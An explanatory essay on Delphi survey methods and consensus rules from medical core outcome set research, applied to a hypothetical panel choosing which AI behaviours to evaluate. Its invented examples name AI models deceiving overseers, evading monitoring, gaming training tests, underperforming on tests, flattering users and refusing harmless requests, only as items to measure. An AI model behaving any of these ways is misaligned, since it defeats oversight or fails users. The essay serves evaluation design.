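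Separate feedback from each group is still the best choice for an AI panel. It did better in three trials and not meaningfully worse in the fourth, and it requires nothing extra. It could settle a few items if users and developers disagree as much as the colorectal patients and professionals did, but it probably won't matter if they agree about nearly everything.

### The reasons people give for changing a rating

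Participants in three surveys on anal, stomach and prostate cancer were asked to explain in their own words why they changed their scores. Between 84% and 97% of participants had changed at least one. In *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020) sorted the 2,298 reasons participants gave.

The most common reason was having had time to reflect, which made up 23% of the reasons the researchers could classify. The second most common was "vicarious thinking" (21%), or trying to see an outcome from someone else's point of view. Other people wrote about an outcome's effect on a patient's life, or said they had since experienced the problem themselves.

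If time to reflect is a main cause of change, some ratings would change between rounds even if the organisers sent out the same questionnaire twice with no feedback. None of the trials by Brookes and colleagues or MacLennan and colleagues included a group that repeated the questionnaire without feedback, so they can show that one kind of feedback works differently from another, but not the total effect of feedback on ratings.

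A longer gap between rounds may give people more time to think. Reflection made up about 16% of the reasons in the survey with a four-week gap, 25% in the one with eight weeks and 38% in the one with 19 weeks. The surveys also differed in other ways, so these figures can't prove a connection. An AI project couldn't wait 19 weeks, because participants might have a newer model in mind by the second round.

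Professionals mentioned patients' scores in 97 of their 1,361 classified reasons, while patients mentioned professionals' scores in 4 of their 707. Patients were more likely to write about their own experience. Fish and colleagues suggest this as another possible explanation for the prostate result, since patients made up about two-thirds of that panel and may have paid little attention to anyone else's ratings.

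These are only the reasons people were willing to write down. In the stomach cancer survey, fewer than a third of the people who could have given a reason did. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not know why they changed a score, or may give the answer they think researchers want. For example, a surgeon would probably rather write that he had thought about what patients go through than admit he felt awkward being the only one to disagree.

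The label "vicarious thinking" is also rather generous. In about two-thirds of the reasons in this category, participants said that other people's scores had influenced them. Some may have looked at a high score from patients and thought about what it is like to live with the symptom, while others may have noticed they were in a minority and moved closer to the rest. Fish and colleagues would have put both in the same category.

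### Learning or conformity

Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, because nobody can see who disagreed with a senior participant and nobody can dominate the discussion. But Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that some pressure remains, because participants can still see what most people think. Members of a minority may therefore give up a correct opinion. Bolger and Wright argue that a Delphi survey improves a judgement only if people further from the truth move more than those closer to it.

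*Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) found signs of majority influence in five surveys of mental health professionals. The 628 participants said whether each of 160 or more categories was relevant to the care of people with schizophrenia, saw what percentage of the panel had said yes, and then answered again. They changed only 11.2% of their answers. Support usually rose in the next round for categories that at least 75% of the panel had called relevant, and usually fell for the rest.

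This could mean that participants joined a strong majority and gave up on items with weaker support. The instructions probably contributed too, since the organisers had asked for the shortest list that would still cover patients' needs. A participant who wanted a short list might have dropped an item that a third of her colleagues didn't think relevant as a sensible compromise, rather than because they had changed her mind or she felt pressure to conform.

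When people make forecasts, researchers can later check whether changing their minds made them more accurate. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future. After each answer, participants saw 6 to 18 other answers with reasons, and two-thirds of these answers always disagreed with their own. Participants changed just over one answer in ten, and the changes did not make their forecasts more accurate overall. Because the majority disagreed with every participant, right or wrong, its size gave no indication of which answer was correct. Only the reasons could have helped, and they came from other members of the public rather than from experts.

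People in that experiment seem stubborn compared with the patients and surgeons who re-rated half the items, but moving from a 7 to an 8 is a much smaller step than moving from yes to no. Ratings of importance also can't be checked for accuracy, because no later event will show whether flattery deserved a 6 or an 8. Some of the beliefs behind a rating, such as what a model can do when nobody is monitoring it, can still be right or wrong.

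### Giving reasons as well as scores

Bolger and Wright recommend that participants explain their judgements and that organisers pass the explanations on. A surgeon who sees a patient's score of 9 learns only that someone cares about the symptom. If the patient adds that she no longer leaves the house because of it, the surgeon can weigh that effect. Fish and colleagues cite a kidney transplant survey in which patients raised their scores after reading professionals' comments, and professionals gained more respect for the effect of some outcomes on patients.

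*The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* describes an experiment in which some experts saw only reasons and others saw reasons plus a statistical summary. Brookes and colleagues report that the two groups changed their opinions by similar amounts, but those who saw only reasons agreed less in the end. This fits the idea that seeing the numbers encourages people to conform. However, more of the experts who saw the numbers dropped out, so some of the extra agreement could be due to people in the minority leaving.

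The prostate survey showed little sign of such a pattern, at least in the overall averages. Those who left had given an average score of 6.0, compared with 5.8 for those who stayed.

Sharing reasons takes extra work, and somebody has to choose which ones to pass on. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* explains that some organisers share every comment, while others share only those from people with unusually high or low ratings. The second approach would help a minority make its case, but it could also make a fringe opinion look common. With 400 users and 50 items, nobody could read every comment, so the organisers might choose two reasons for a high rating and two for a low one from each group. They should ask a member of each group to check the reasons chosen from it.

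### Feedback can make the list longer

A core outcome set is meant to be short, but feedback doesn't always help shorten it. *Choosing outcomes for a core outcome set* (Coulman, Brookes and colleagues, 2015) counted the items in a survey on obesity surgery that at least 70% of a group had rated 8 or 9. After feedback, the number rose from 18 to 36 among clinicians and from 25 to 49 among patients.

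Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development*, tried to prevent this in a later survey of clinicians. They gave half of the clinicians an extra summary of the five highest-rated items in each section, to help them concentrate on what mattered most. It made little difference: out of 97 items, the number that at least 70% of participants rated critical rose from 53 to 66 with the summary and from 58 to 70 without it. The researchers suggest that participants may have focused so much on agreeing that they forgot they were supposed to choose between items.

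In the schizophrenia surveys, where the instructions asked for a short list, moderately supported categories lost support after feedback. Nobody has tested whether the instructions caused the difference, and those surveys used yes-or-no answers rather than a nine-point scale. An AI project could still easily tell participants at the start of each round that the final list will include only about ten behaviours.

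### When users rate behaviours they have never met

Patients in the surgical surveys had lived with the illness, so they could compare a surgeon's rating with their own experience. Those in the cancer surveys seldom said that professionals had influenced them. Few users of a chat assistant have knowingly encountered a model that evades monitoring or deliberately does badly on a test, so many will probably follow safety researchers if they see that the researchers rated such a behaviour 8 or 9. Lymph node harvest is perhaps the closest medical comparison, since patients don't experience it directly, but patients who saw the professionals' scores for it ended up further from those scores.

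Users can reasonably defer to the researchers, just as a passenger who has never flown a plane can accept a pilot's opinion about which faults are dangerous. The problem is how the organisers report the result. Suppose 90% of safety researchers and 45% of users rate "evades monitoring" critical in the first round. The users then see the researchers' ratings, and in the second round 75% of them rate it critical. If an item needs 70% of each group, it now passes, and the published list will report that both groups consider it critical. But the 30-point rise among users may add no information beyond what the researchers had already supplied.

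Users have less reason to defer to researchers on priorities, since researchers have no special knowledge of whether testers should spend their time checking if a model evades monitoring or if a chatbot encourages a lonely person to stop seeing friends.

The organisers could separate these influences by explaining unfamiliar behaviours before they show anyone's scores. Users would rate the list, read a short explanation with reasons from several groups, and rate the list again. They would see the scores only in a third round. If their ratings rose after the explanation, they had probably learned something about the behaviour. If the ratings rose only after the scores appeared, the users were relying on the researchers' judgement or on the majority's, and readers of the final list should know that.

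The organisers could also add scores to a randomised test of explanations. With 400 users, they could form four groups of 100 and have one group simply rate the list again. These averages for "evades monitoring" are invented.

| What users see before rating again | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| An explanation | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Safety researchers' scores | 5.0 | 6.8 |
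| Both | 5.0 | 7.1 |

In this example, reflection accounts for 0.3 points. The explanation alone adds 1.2 points, and the scores alone add 1.5, even though they contain no information about the behaviour itself. Once users have read the explanation, the scores add only 0.6. The organisers could decide to show explanations without scores for items like this one, since most of the movement would come from something users could judge for themselves.

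Developers' ratings need more care because showing them during the survey could affect the result even if the organisers don't count developers' votes. Users who see that developers consider flattery unimportant might lower their own ratings, as some patients seem to have done with passing blood. It would be safer to withhold developers' scores until after the last round. Before then, the organisers could share only developers' reasons and evidence, marked as coming from developers, so that the other groups could still take account of what developers know.

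Whichever feedback the organisers use, they should publish each group's ratings from every round, because the first-round ratings are the only ones people give before seeing anyone else's. The organisers should also report how many users first chose "unable to score" and then rated the item critical after seeing the researchers' scores, since those users are the most likely to have adopted the researchers' opinion.

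## The rule that turns ratings into a list

After the last survey round, the organisers decide which items to accept using a consensus rule, a numerical condition that an item's ratings have to meet. A common rule in medicine accepts an item if at least 70% of each stakeholder group rate it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% of each group rate it 1 to 3. In *Protocol for the development of a core outcome set for stillbirth care*, Bakhbakhi, Fraser and colleagues (2022) explain that the two percentages are chosen so that most people consider an accepted outcome critical and only a small minority consider it unimportant.

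The second condition changes the result only for items that 70% to 85% of a group rate critical. Above 85%, fewer than 15% of the group are left who could rate the item 1 to 3, so it meets the condition automatically. Within the range, the result depends on how the rest of the group rate the item. Suppose 75% of users rate "refuses to discuss medication doses" critical. The item passes if the other 25% give it a 5, but fails if they give it a 2 because they welcome the caution. The condition also lets a few people in a small group block an item. Three developers in a group of 20 make up 15%, so if they rate an item 1 to 3, it fails even if the other 17 give it a 9.

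Small differences in wording matter too. Some projects require "over 70%" instead of "at least 70%", which in a group of 20 raises the number of votes needed from 14 to 15.

An item that fails the rule isn't always rejected. In their neonatal project, Webbe and colleagues would reject an outcome only if over 70% of every group rated it 1 to 3 and fewer than 15% of every group rated it critical. They classified everything between acceptance and rejection as "no consensus". Since people tend to rate generously, few items score low enough to be rejected, and "no consensus" can cover a large part of the list. Some organisers take those items to the meeting that follows the survey.

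### Who can add an item and who can block one

The common rule gives every group a veto. Other rules shift power between groups. The table shows what one group could do alone under each rule, assuming a panel of 100 users, 40 safety researchers and 20 developers.

| An item passes if it has enough support from | Can one group add an item alone? | Can one group block an item alone? |
|---|---|---|
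| Every group | No | Yes |
| Any group | Yes | No |
| Two of the three groups, including users | No | Only users can |
| The whole panel, pooled | No | Users and researchers can, developers can't |
| Every group, or over 90% of one group | Yes, if it is nearly unanimous | Yes, unless another group is nearly unanimous |

Requiring every group's support protects a minority from tests it considers pointless, but it also lets that minority keep out tests that everyone else wants. If any one group's support is enough, no group can block a test, but groups may have to accept tests they consider pointless. Polis, an online tool for public consultations, also scores statements by their support across groups, though it forms the groups from people's votes.

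Medical projects have tried several compromises. *How to reach agreement* (Webbe, Allin and colleagues, 2023) lists nine published rules. An eczema project, for example, accepted an outcome if over 60% of participants rated it critical in three of four groups, and consumers had to be one of the three. Consumers could therefore veto an outcome, but no single group of professionals could.

In *COHESION*, Quirke, Ariff and colleagues (2023) let parents add outcomes instead. The project studied neonatal encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function in newborn babies. Of the 222 participants, 99 were parents or caregivers. An outcome passed if it met the 70% and 15% conditions in the whole panel, or if over 70% of parents rated it critical. By the end of the survey, 48 outcomes had passed and 38 were undecided. The organisers took both sets to the meetings, so the rule had done little to shorten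 the list, which was eventually cut to seven.

In *coreSCD*, a project on sickle cell disease, patients had a weaker form of this power. They could keep an outcome under consideration but couldn't put it on the list by themselves. In the first two rounds, an outcome stayed under consideration if at least 70% of patients rated it critical, even if the panel as a whole gave it less support. In the final round, the organisers dropped this protection and accepted only outcomes with at least 70% support from the whole panel.

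Another compromise is to let one group add an outcome by itself if its members support it almost unanimously. Knaapen, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Establishing a core outcome set for treatment of uncomplicated appendicitis in children*, planned to apply the common rule to parents and surgeons, but also to accept any outcome that over 90% of either group rated critical. They reasoned that such strong support from one group is enough to justify including an outcome. This works best if people are selective, because a group that rates nearly everything critical could add much of the list by itself.

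Adding groups also makes an every-group rule stricter and an any-group rule looser, even if nobody's opinion changes, because each group is only a sample of the people it represents. Suppose an alignment panel has five independently sampled groups. If an item has enough support in the wider population that each group has a 90% chance of reaching 70%, the chance that all five reach it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If an unpopular item has a 10% chance of reaching 70% in each group by luck, the chance that at least one group accepts it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

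### Nine rules applied to the same ratings

Webbe and colleagues applied their nine rules to the final ratings from their own neonatal survey and from one on gastroschisis, a birth defect in which a baby's intestines protrude through a hole in the abdomen.

| Rule | Gastroschisis: accepted out of 87 | Neonatal: accepted out of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of all participants score it above 7 | 7 | 5 |
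| Over 70% of each group score it 7–9, under 15% score it 1–3 | 18 | 15 |
| Over 75% of all participants score it 7–9 | 25 | 21 |
| Average above 7 in every group | 26 | 24 |
| Over 70% of each group score it 7–9, or 90% of any one group do, with under 15% scoring it 1–3 | 27 | 20 |
| Over 70% of all participants score it 7–9, under 15% score it 1–3 | 27 | 24 |
| Over 60% score it 7–9 in three of four groups, including consumers | 33 | 29 |
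| Median of 7–9 in every group | 39 | 44 |
| Over 80% of all participants score it 6–9 | 39 | 44 |

The lists range from 5 to 44 outcomes, although the ratings in each survey stayed the same. Two of the rules use the same percentages, but one applies them to the pooled groups and the other to every group separately. The pooled rule accepted nine more outcomes in each survey. Allowing one group to add an outcome with 90% support lengthened the every-group list by nine outcomes in the gastroschisis survey and five in the neonatal survey.

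The choice of summary figure made much less difference. Webbe and colleagues ranked the outcomes by mean score, by median score and by the share of participants who rated them critical, and each pair of rankings had a correlation above 0.9. An outcome's ranks by mean and by percentage were usually within about 11 places of each other. Ranks by median differed more, by up to about 21 places, probably because scores from 1 to 9 produce many tied medians. The rankings agreed best on the most important outcomes, near the top. An organiser can therefore choose between a mean and a percentage largely for convenience, but needs to think much harder about where to set the cutoff and how to combine the groups.

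To find the best rule, Webbe and colleagues compared each list with the core outcome set that the project eventually adopted. They scored the rules with Youden's index, which medical researchers use to judge how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones. Here it is the share of the final core outcomes that the rule accepted, minus the share of all other outcomes that it accepted. A perfect rule scores 1, and one that picks outcomes at random scores about 0.

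In the neonatal survey, for example, 12 of the 114 outcomes ended up in the core set. The counts below follow from the published scores and list sizes.

- The strictest rule accepted five core outcomes and nothing else, so its score was 5/12 − 0/102 = 0.42.
- The two loosest rules accepted all 12 core outcomes and 32 others, and each scored 12/12 − 32/102 = 0.69.
- The every-group rule accepted 11 core outcomes and four others, and scored 11/12 − 4/102 = 0.88.
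- With the 90% exception added, the every-group rule accepted all 12 and eight others, and scored 12/12 − 8/102 = 0.92.

That last score was the highest in either survey. But in the gastroschisis survey the same rule scored only 0.34, close to the lowest score of 0.32. The pooled rule with the 70% and 15% conditions scored highest there, at 0.62. The scores are very uncertain because that project had only eight core outcomes. Webbe and colleagues do not recommend any one rule.

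The comparison also has a weakness that more surveys would only partly fix. People at the final meetings had seen the survey results, and the rule each project used had influenced what they discussed, so the pooled rule may have done best for gastroschisis partly because that project had used it. Even without this advantage, a high score would show only that a rule predicted the meeting's choices, not that it found the outcomes that matter most.

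A rule that selects items for a meeting should probably be more generous than one that settles the final list. People at the meeting can remove an unnecessary item in a few minutes, but they may never discuss one that the rule has excluded. *Delphi procedure in core outcome set development* (De Meyer, Kottner and colleagues, 2019) similarly suggests using a nine-point rating scale to prepare for a further vote or a meeting and a three-point scale for the final decision, because the nine-point scale let through nearly twice as many outcomes in the study.

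### A rule that changed after the survey

A rule may accept far more outcomes than organisers can use, as happened in *A Core Outcome Set for Stillbirth Care* (Bakhbakhi, Davies and colleagues, 2025). The survey began with 542 people, mostly bereaved parents and relatives, who rated 100 outcomes and suggested eight more. The planned rule accepted an outcome if over 70% of at least one group (families or professionals) rated it critical and fewer than 15% of at least one group rated it 1 to 3. Families could therefore get an outcome accepted even if every professional considered it unimportant.

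This rule would have sent over 77 outcomes to the consensus meetings. After the second and final round, Bakhbakhi and colleagues consulted their steering committee and made the rule stricter. An outcome now needed a critical rating from over 75% of at least one group, and fewer than 15% "across all stakeholder groups" could rate it 1 to 3. That left 65 outcomes. If the new 15% limit applied to each group separately, professionals could also now block outcomes that parents wanted, which is a bigger change than raising the threshold from 70% to 75%.

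The protocol partly provided for this change. If too many outcomes passed, the steering committee could review the rule after the first round, and the protocol suggested raising the threshold to 80% or counting only scores of 8 and 9. It also warned against losing the variation in parents' views. But it didn't mention 75%, and the team made the change a round later than planned, when they already had the final ratings. Bakhbakhi and colleagues reported the change openly and had a practical reason for it, but readers can't know whether they would have chosen the same threshold if they hadn't seen which outcomes it removed.

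The survey ended without consensus on stigma, but people at the meetings asked to reconsider it, partly because researchers had already developed a way to measure it. It became one of the eight core outcomes, but would have been left out if the organisers had treated the rule as final.

Another stillbirth project, *A meta-core outcome set for stillbirth prevention and bereavement care following stillbirth*, covered low- and middle-income countries and used the every-group rule, which again accepted many outcomes. The organisers kept the rule and took all the outcomes to the meeting, but asked participants to rank their top ten beforehand. This also departed from the protocol, but it let participants choose what to cut, which a new threshold would not have allowed.

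### A worked example with six behaviours

The ratings in this example are invented. A panel of 100 users, 40 safety researchers and 20 developers has rated six behaviours, and the first three columns of figures show what percentage of each group rated each behaviour critical. For every behaviour, fewer than 15% of each group gave a rating of 1 to 3, so only the 70% threshold matters.

| Behaviour | Users | Researchers | Developers | Pooled | Equal average of groups |
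|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents facts | 92% | 75% | 85% | 86.9% | 84.0% |
| Flatters users | 62% | 85% | 60% | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| Deceives its overseers | 60% | 95% | 75% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 88% | 35% | 75% | 73.1% | 66.0% |
| Leaks private data | 94% | 65% | 75% | 84.4% | 78.0% |
| Games its training tests | 35% | 90% | 90% | 55.6% | 71.7% |

The pooled figure is the percentage across all three groups combined. For "deceives its overseers", 60 users (60% of 100), 38 researchers (95% of 40) and 15 developers (75% of 20) make 113 out of 160 people, or 70.6%. The equal average is the mean of the three groups' percentages, regardless of group size, which is (60 + 95 + 75) ÷ 3 = 76.7%.

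| Rule | Behaviours accepted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Every group | Invents facts | 1 |
| Two groups, including users | Invents facts, refuses harmless requests, leaks private data | 3 |
| Every group, or over 90% of one group | Invents facts, deceives its overseers, leaks private data | 3 |
| Pooled | Invents facts, deceives its overseers, refuses harmless requests, leaks private data | 4 |
| Equal average | Invents facts, deceives its overseers, leaks private data, games its training tests | 4 |
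| Any group | All six | 6 |

Under the every-group rule, users veto three behaviours and researchers veto two. Leaking private data fails even though 84.4% of the panel consider it critical, because only 26 of the 40 researchers do, two short of the 28 the rule requires.

The 90% exception puts leaks of private data back on the list because more than 90% of users rated them critical, and deception of overseers because more than 90% of researchers did. Gaming training tests stays off because exactly 90% of both researchers and developers rated it critical, and the rule requires more than 90%. It would have made the list if one more researcher had rated it critical, or if the rule had said "at least 90%".

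When votes are pooled, the result depends on how many people are recruited from each group. Deception of overseers has 113 votes and needs 112. Suppose the organisers recruit another 20 users with the same range of opinions as the first 100. The item then gets 72 + 38 + 15 = 125 votes out of 180, or 69.4%, and fails. Organisers who added these users to make the survey more representative would have removed a test that 95% of the safety researchers considered critical.

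Equal averaging avoids this problem but gives each developer five times as much influence as each user, because the 20 developers together count as much as the 100 users. It accepts as many behaviours as pooling does, but it includes gaming of training tests, which worries researchers and developers, instead of refusals, which bother users.

The organisers could choose other weights. If the two professional groups equally split the weight that users don't have, refusals pass when users have at least 45.5% of the total weight, and gaming of training tests passes when users have at most 36.4%. Both fail when the users' share is between those figures. The organisers can't use statistics to find the correct weight, because it depends on how much say users ought to have compared with people who study or build the systems.

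RAND, the research organisation that developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s, cites evidence that weighting individuals by their confidence gives less accurate results than no weighting, although it might seem a more neutral solution. Weighting by confidence could also favour confident people over knowledgeable ones.

If the organisers publish developers' ratings but don't count them, the list changes again. Flattery now passes, with an average of 73.5% across the other two groups, and gaming of training tests now fails, with 62.5%. In the pooled count, deception of overseers has 98 of 140 votes, exactly 70%, so it passes if the rule is "at least 70%" and fails if the rule is "over 70%".

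### What fixing the rule in advance can and can't cure

Webbe and colleagues, RAND and COS-STAD all advise organisers to set the rule before they see the results. In the example, someone who already had the ratings could find a reasonable-looking rule to exclude any behaviour except inventing facts. A company that didn't want a test for gaming training tests could pool the votes, and one that didn't want a test for refusals could average the groups. Setting the rule beforehand prevents this if the organisers publish it and specify everything that affects the result: the groups, their weights, the thresholds, whether exactly 70% is enough, and what happens to people who chose "unable to score".

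The plan should also set the number of rounds. Otherwise, organisers can get a longer list without changing the rule by adding rounds until enough items pass. RAND recommends deciding the number at the start, because continuing until people agree can force a consensus and hide disagreement.

A rule fixed before the survey can still favour one side, because organisers often have a fair idea of what each group thinks. Anyone who expects most users to care little about gaming training tests can predict that an every-group rule will exclude that item, and can choose the rule for that reason. Representatives of all the groups should therefore agree on the rule together. The organisers could first show them a table of invented ratings like the one above, so that people without statistical training can see how each rule would affect the items they care about.

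Setting a threshold before the ratings are in does not make it less arbitrary or stop people from rating almost everything critical. The stillbirth project still had 65 outcomes after raising its threshold. Organisers can plan a second step for this case, such as having each group rank the items if more than 20 pass. This is better than reserving a general right to make the rule stricter, because it leaves nothing to decide after the ratings are in.

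They could also fix the number of places and accept the highest-ranked items, which guarantees a short list but leaves open how to combine the groups' ratings. With three places in the example, pooling the ratings would put inventing facts, leaking private data and refusing harmless requests on the list. Equal averaging would replace refusing harmless requests with deceiving overseers.

The every-group rule with a 90% exception seems sensible for a first alignment project, with developers' ratings published but not counted. Under this rule, a group's size doesn't determine its influence, and a group that feels strongly about a behaviour can get it accepted but can't add everything it likes. In the example, the rule would accept inventing facts, deceiving overseers and leaking private data for measurement, and leave the other three behaviours unresolved.

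The organisers should also report the lists that the alternative rules would have produced. In the example, inventing facts makes the list under all six rules, leaking private data under five, and flattery under only one. A developer deciding which tests to build first could rely on the first two with some confidence. Flattery, which 62% of users and 85% of researchers rated critical, would need further discussion between the two groups.

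## Settling what the survey leaves in dispute

The every-group rule with a 90% exception left three of the example's six behaviours unresolved: flattering users, refusing harmless requests and gaming training tests. Medical researchers usually take such items to a consensus meeting. Williamson and colleagues recommend holding one, but they found little evidence on how to run it. Most of the meetings they reviewed lasted about half a day, and the published accounts often left out who had chaired them.

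### What happens at the meeting

Organisers usually invite people who completed the survey. Some ask in the last round who is willing to attend, then choose at random from the volunteers. Organisers can also check whether the attendees' ratings resemble everyone else's. If the ten users who came to a meeting on chat assistants had all rated flattery as trivial, the organisers would want to know that before the vote.

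*Developing a core outcome set for interventions to improve discharge* (Tyler, Wright and colleagues, 2020) describes a meeting about patients leaving psychiatric hospitals. A chair from outside the research team presented the survey results group by group, starting with the 15 outcomes that had passed. The chair asked whether there was any fundamental reason to leave one out and made sure everyone could speak. Participants then voted by putting cards in envelopes, and an outcome needed 75% of the votes. Nobody saw the results until the voting was over, so the result for one outcome couldn't influence the vote on the next. The group discussed an outcome that had failed in the survey only if somebody asked to bring it back.

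How organisers display the survey results can affect the discussion. *Development of a Core Outcome Set for the research and assessment* of inoperable malignant bowel obstruction, a blockage caused by cancer, sorted 24 outcomes by how many stakeholder groups had rated them critical. Outcomes rated critical by five to seven groups were in the high category, those with three or four were in the middle, and those with two or fewer were in the low one. These categories are easy to read, but they hide which groups rated each outcome critical. If an AI project did the same, a behaviour that only safety researchers considered critical would be labelled "low" at the meeting.

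The chair has to draw quiet people into the discussion without pressuring them. Young and Bagley (2016), in *Including patients in core outcome set development*, report on three workshops with about 100 patients, clinicians and researchers, who tended to prefer a chair skilled in running discussions to an expert on the illness. A meeting on alignment evaluations would probably need the same kind of chair, since a safety researcher could easily end up answering the questions instead of asking them.

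### From 23 outcomes to 12

McNair and colleagues held separate meetings for patients and professionals to discuss the 23 outcomes left after their colorectal cancer survey. Fourteen patients and caregivers met in 2013. Professionals met twice at surgical congresses in 2014 because the first meeting, with 61 people, ran out of time. The second had 35 people. Everyone voted on electronic keypads. The table shows the last vote each group took on eight of the outcomes.

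| Outcome | Professionals in favour | Patients in favour | On the final list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer recurrence | 90% | 64% | Yes |
| Leak where the surgeon rejoined the bowel | 57% | 79% | Yes |
| Death around the time of the operation | 95% | 29% | Yes |
| Stoma rate (how many patients need a bag for waste) | 45% | 93% | Yes |
| Infection of the wound | 23% | 100% | Yes |
| Sudden urges to use the toilet | 19% | 71% | Yes |
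| Return to hospital | 23% | 36% | No |
| Number of lymph nodes removed | 16% | 0% | No |

Professionals accepted six outcomes and patients accepted 13, but only five were the same. McNair and colleagues kept all 14 outcomes that either group had accepted, then merged overlapping ones to reach 12. Six of the 12 are on the list only because patients voted for them.

Death around the time of the operation is on the list only because of the professionals. Patients knew that few people die during this surgery and thought long-term survival covered it, while surgeons saw it as a sign of how well they had operated. A survey score couldn't have shown that the two groups disagreed about what the outcome was for.

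Discussion also changed minds at the patients' meeting. Votes in favour of complications of a stoma rose from six to 13, while votes for the number of lymph nodes removed fell from seven to none. McNair and colleagues did not record who changed their votes, so it isn't clear whether the patients had learned something or gone along with the others.

In the survey's first round, 91% of professionals rated conversion to open surgery highly, yet only 24% voted for it at the professionals' first meeting. Many of the voters had not taken the survey, since it was British and the meetings were international. Calling an outcome important is also easier than saying that every trial must measure it.

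The voting rules also affected the result. McNair and colleagues had planned to drop an outcome only if fewer than 33% voted for it. They lowered this to 25% at the rushed first meeting, and used a simple majority when two votes had not settled the matter. At the professionals' last vote, stoma rate lost by 17 votes to 16 and repeat operations lost with 38% in favour. Both would have stayed on the list under the 33% rule. Stoma rate stayed on because of the patients' votes, but repeat operations did not.

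### Meetings that overrule the survey

The eleven people at the meeting on psychiatric discharge cut the list much further, from 15 outcomes to four: readmission, suicide, psychological distress and quality of life. They dropped patients' involvement in planning their discharge, which every service user and relative in the survey had supported measuring. They kept readmission, although it had less support from service users and relatives (77%) than any other outcome that passed in the first round. The participants had discussed feasibility before voting, which may have favoured events that hospitals already count. Tyler and colleagues acknowledge that many people who took part online were absent from the meeting.

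By contrast, the 21 participants in the meeting described in *What is important to people with dementia living at home?* confirmed all ten outcomes that had passed the survey and added three of the 24 undecided ones. Organisers of an AI project should therefore decide in advance whether meeting participants may remove behaviours that passed the survey. If they may, the organisers should publish a reason for each removal. Otherwise, a dozen people could discard a test that 400 users had voted for because it would be awkward to run.

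### Equal standing in the room

In November 2015, the team behind the haemodialysis survey held a two-hour workshop in San Diego to discuss the early results. *Establishing Core Outcome Domains in Hemodialysis* (Tong, Manns and colleagues, 2017) reports that 8 patients or caregivers and 47 professionals attended. The organisers paid for the patients' travel and couldn't afford to bring more. They split everyone into four mixed groups of 10 to 12, each with at least one patient or caregiver and typically two.

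Some participants thought the survey had already given professionals too much influence. Cardiovascular disease and problems with vascular access had risen into the patients' top ten in the second round, while the professionals' ratings had hardly moved. One professional asked whether the influence was "asymmetrical". Others replied that they had raised their scores to reflect what patients wanted. The results did show such increases, but they were too small to bring those outcomes into the professionals' top ten.

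The workshop also revealed that patients and professionals understood "dialysis adequacy" differently. Patients had given it their highest rating, which surprised the professionals. Kidney specialists use the term for a laboratory measure of how well the machine cleans the blood, but patients at the workshop took it to mean that treatment left them well enough to get on with their lives. The professionals concluded that the patients' top priority was really wellbeing. The two groups had appeared to agree in the survey partly because they were rating different things under one name. Members of an AI panel could do the same when they rate "honesty".

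One patient pointed out that the survey had split normal life into work, travel, family and friends, so none of these could rank first, though together they might have. Tong and colleagues nevertheless report that the workshop recommended limiting each core outcome to a single attribute that all groups understand in the same way.

Studies of patients who help run research projects describe similar difficulties. In the review *Preparing for patient partnership* (2020), five of the 11 studies that named specific barriers mentioned jargon and four mentioned unequal power. A researcher quoted in *What does patient engagement mean for Canadian National Transplant Research Program Researchers?* felt "very free to speak" at a workshop but thought patients might be intimidated. *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT* also lists the relationship between patients and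 doctors as a challenge. These are impressions, and they don't show how many votes would have changed if everyone had felt equally confident.

Separate meetings are one remedy. *Agreement on what to measure in randomised controlled trials in burn care*, a study protocol, chose them so that patients could talk without worrying about professionals' views, though it acknowledges that nobody knows whether separate or joint meetings work better. Some participants in Young and Bagley's workshops feared that professionals would dominate a joint meeting, while others objected to assuming that patients couldn't hold their own. In separate meetings, though, the groups never hear each other's reasons, and the organisers have to combine two lists afterwards.

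Holding a preparatory meeting for patients before the joint one avoids some of this drawback. *Redesigning a Web-Based Stakeholder Consensus Meeting About Core Outcomes for Clinical Trials* (2021) reports feedback from nine of the 12 people who voted at an online meeting, and all nine found the advance information helpful. A preparatory session with the study team also led the organisers to change parts of the schedule that might not have worked.

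Other projects change how the joint meeting works. *The COMiT'ID Study*, on tinnitus, planned for equal numbers of patients and professionals, with "table hosts" to keep small groups on topic and "patient buddies" to support the patients. It also used the nominal group technique, which gives a shy person's ideas the same starting position as a professor's. Everyone first contributes ideas, the group removes duplicates, and people then rank what remains.

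For an AI project, the users could meet first, watch a demonstration of each unfamiliar behaviour and ask basic questions without experts present. They would then join the researchers in small groups, and the organisers would count each group's votes separately.

### What to do when people still disagree

If the disagreement lasts, organisers can drop the item, as under an every-group rule, or keep whatever any group wants, as in the colorectal project. A middle option is to sort items into tiers. The haemodialysis project planned a core of about three to five outcomes that all groups considered critical and that every trial would measure. Other outcomes would go into an "outer core" or a research agenda. OMERACT also sorts outcomes into tiers. In *Development of a core outcome set for physiotherapy trials in adults with bronchiectasis*, which concerns a lung disease, the organisers needed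 to shorten a list of 36 outcomes. They asked participants to separate outcomes that every trial should measure from those that are important but not always necessary.

Organisers can also treat the disagreement as a result worth publishing. A policy Delphi is a survey designed to map people's different positions and their reasons for them, instead of seeking consensus. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used one in 2024 to study European AI policy (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 experts, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds.

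For many questions, respondents rated separately how likely and how desirable something was, and could add comments. For example, 86% of respondents thought strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, but few thought it likely. The comments showed that experts who gave similar ratings of AI's risks were worried about different things, some about harm to society in the near future and others about threats to human survival.

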